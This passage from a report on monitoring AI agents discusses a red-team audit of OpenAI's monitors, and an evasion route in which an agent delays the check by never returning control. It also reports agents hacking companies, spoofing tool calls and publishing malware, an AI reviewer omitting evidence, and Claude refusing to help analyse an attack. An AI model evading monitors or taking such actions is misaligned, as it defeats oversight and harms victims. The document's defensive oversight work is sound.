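*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the deeper check at OpenAI, a three-week exercise by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The two had access to OpenAI's code, its monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff members. They wanted to know what share of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could avoid the monitor.

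Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives an estimate that 75% to 94% of the relevant internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. Eligible traffic was supposed to reach a monitor, though an error could still stop it. The estimate excluded an internal research service whose traffic could not be measured. For OpenAI's Codex coding agents, 99.2% of the traffic was eligible, but a fault in how the monitor handled long runs probably left around 10% of that eligible traffic unmonitored between May and July. OpenAI's staff had already found this fault and fixed it during the exercise.

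Gaps like these reduce the recall of the whole review. If 85% of runs reach a monitor that catches 80% of the cases it sees, and cases are equally common in monitored and unmonitored runs, overall recall is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. Planted cases would reveal this loss only if they followed the same route as real runs. Inserting them directly into the monitor's input would give a measured recall of 80%.

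The exercise also showed that the monitor started only when an agent returned control to its user, so an agent could postpone the check indefinitely by continuing to act. METR could not determine whether any agent had done this. OpenAI has told METR that it fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. The exercise covered the system as it was on or before July 21, so its figures may not describe OpenAI's current coverage.

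Even investigators with good access depend on the company's records. After the Hugging Face break-in, Redwood Research and METR reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left out evidence and was overconfident, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. At least 96 of the transcripts contained successfully spoofed tool calls. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that reviewers should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure.

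### Reports from people affected

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself, using its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. Anthropic's Claude models refused to help because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

Many affected organizations notice nothing, as with Anthropic's July incidents and the Philadelphia tip. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June, and that OpenAI sent its notice nearly three months later to a public email inbox.

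Workplace fraud most often comes to light through tips. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. No other method uncovered more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and people outside the organization, mostly customers and suppliers, supplied 34%.

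The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third came to light within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. The delay varied with the means of detection:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit or management review | 12 months |
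| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months |

These figures cover only frauds that were eventually found, and automated monitoring may catch the kinds that are easiest to find early. But the figures are a good reason to use both logs and tips, since tips uncovered far more frauds and monitoring caught frauds sooner.

Tips may be less effective for detecting agents' unrequested actions than for detecting fraud by people. In 84% of ACFE's fraud cases, the fraudster showed at least one behavioral warning sign, such as refusing to take vacations. Coworkers can notice such signs in a person, but an agent shows few of them, so the requester or a customer has to notice the action itself and may not learn of it without being told.

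Regular statements to requesters would help with this. Messages and forms sent to outsiders should include the company's name, a notice that an agent sent them, a contact address and a run number. In AISI's test, a member of the public questioned the malicious code, but the agent was using invented identities, so that person had no obvious way to know whom to tell.

Reporting should also be easy for people outside the company. Among people who used a formal channel in ACFE's study, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% a telephone hotline, with some using more than one. The median time to detect fraud was 11 months in organizations with formal channels and 17 months in those without, though organizations with formal channels may also have had better controls of other kinds. People who reported informally most often told a direct supervisor, so managers and customer service staff need to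 know where to send a complaint about an agent.

Whoever receives a complaint then has to be able to find the agent's run. If a customer writes that a delivery address changed on Tuesday, they should be able to search the address log, identify the agent and preserve the transcript on the day the complaint arrives. Reviewers should also search for similar cases, since the customer who complains may be one of hundreds affected.

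### A monthly plan for 200,000 runs

The following plan combines the methods for a company with 200,000 agent runs a month. Every rate in the plan is an assumption that the company should replace with its own measurements after the first month. It assumes that 200 runs (0.1%) contain an unrequested action. Of these, 40 are among the 4,000 high-risk runs, which involve payments, deletions or sensitive records, and 160 are among the other 196,000.

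If a run has a task template or an approved plan, scripts check the run against it. A strong language model reads every high-risk run. Scripts, outlier scores and a small language model screen the rest, and the strong model reads whatever they flag.

| Stage | Runs checked | Assumed rates | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of ordinary runs | 196,000 | Flags 3% of runs, including 75% of real cases | 5,880 flags, 120 of them real |
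| Strong model | 9,880, including all high-risk runs | Keeps 90% of real cases and 3% of others | 436 flags, 144 of them real |
| People | 436 | Recognize 90% of real cases and dismiss all false flags | About 130 findings |

People also read a random sample of all runs, check planted cases, reread some dismissed flags and answer outside reports.

| Work | Number | Assumed time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
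| Checking flags | 436 | 10 minutes each | 73 |
| Confirming findings with requesters and independent logs | 130 | 30 minutes each | 65 |
| Reading a random sample | 300 | 20 minutes each | 100 |
| Planted cases | 60 | 20 minutes to prepare each, and 10 to check each of about 43 that get flagged | 27 |
| Rereading dismissed flags | 50 | 10 minutes each | 8 |
| Answering outside reports | 20 | 1 hour each | 20 |
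| Total | | | 293 |

That is about two full-time jobs. At $60 an hour, staff time costs about $17,600. The models cost about $3,500 at the prices and transcript lengths assumed in the earlier cost example, not counting any second reading without the reasoning text.

The estimate is most sensitive to the strong model's false alarms. If the model kept 10% of clean runs instead of 3%, people would have 1,116 flags to check, which would take 186 hours instead of 73.

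The review misses 70 of the 200 cases. The first check misses 40, the strong model 16 and the human reviewers 14. Because the first check misses the most, the company could set it to flag more runs. If flagging 6% of ordinary runs raised its recall from 75% to 85%, the review would find about 13 more cases and add about $1,500 in model costs and 32 hours of checking.

The company would not know that 70 cases remained, but it could estimate the number from the planted cases. If its reviewers found 39 of the 60 planted cases, estimated recall would be 65% (range about 52% to 76%). Dividing the 130 findings by this recall gives about 200 affected runs, or between about 170 and 250 given the uncertainty in recall. The company would therefore estimate that between 40 and 120 cases remained unfound, provided that the planted cases resembled the real ones.

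The random sample does not depend on that condition, but it is much less precise. It would contain no cases in about three months out of four, and a month with no cases would rule out only a prevalence above about 1%, or 2,000 runs. Four cases in a year's sample of 3,600 runs would give an estimate of about 220 affected runs a month, with a range from about 60 to 570, even if the readers recognized every case they saw. If the sample kept producing more cases than the planted-case estimate implied, the company would have reason to suspect that agents were taking a kind of action that nobody had planted.

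Reviewers should also record which method flagged each finding, so that they can apply capture–recapture without reading more logs. Because the strong model filters all the flags in this plan, the comparison can't account for cases that model always rejects. To estimate how many there are, the company would have to send some of the first-stage flags directly to people.

### When review comes too late

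Post hoc review is unsuitable when an action can cause serious, irreversible harm before anyone reads the log. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for only about an hour, but 15 systems installed it in that time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). A daily review would have been too late to prevent those installations.

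Fast monitoring may not be enough to stop an agent quickly. Rein notes that in one incident at OpenAI, monitoring flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that relies on quick detection also has to give somebody the authority and means to stop the agent immediately.

For actions with a financial cost, a rough calculation can show when approval is worthwhile. A company should hold an action for approval if:

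chance it is unrequested × loss it could not recover × share of bad actions the approver would stop > cost of asking

Suppose 0.1% of payments are unrequested, an approver would stop half of those, and each approval costs $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour). For a $5,000 payment that the company could not recover, the expected saving is $2.50, so approval is worthwhile. For a $60 refund, the expected saving is 3 cents, so a later review makes more sense. Asking for approval of every refund would also train people to approve requests without reading them.

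Some harms are too serious or uncertain to weigh this way. A company should require live approval, or block the agent, before it publishes software, changes a patient's medication, deletes records that have no backup or tests an attack that could reach real systems. After its incidents, Anthropic required outside evaluators to monitor agents continuously, according to TechSpot.

Live blocking also has gaps. Anthropic tested existing safeguards on its three main incidents and found that the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but those for the automatic mode of its coding product would have blocked only two. A company still needs to review the logs for actions that the blocker allowed.

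A short delay or a backup can make some irreversible actions reversible. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and keep deleted records recoverable for several months. The recovery period has to be longer than the time it takes to find and confirm a case. If a company keeps deleted records for 30 days and reviews its logs once a month, it could discover an unrequested deletion a day after losing the last copy.
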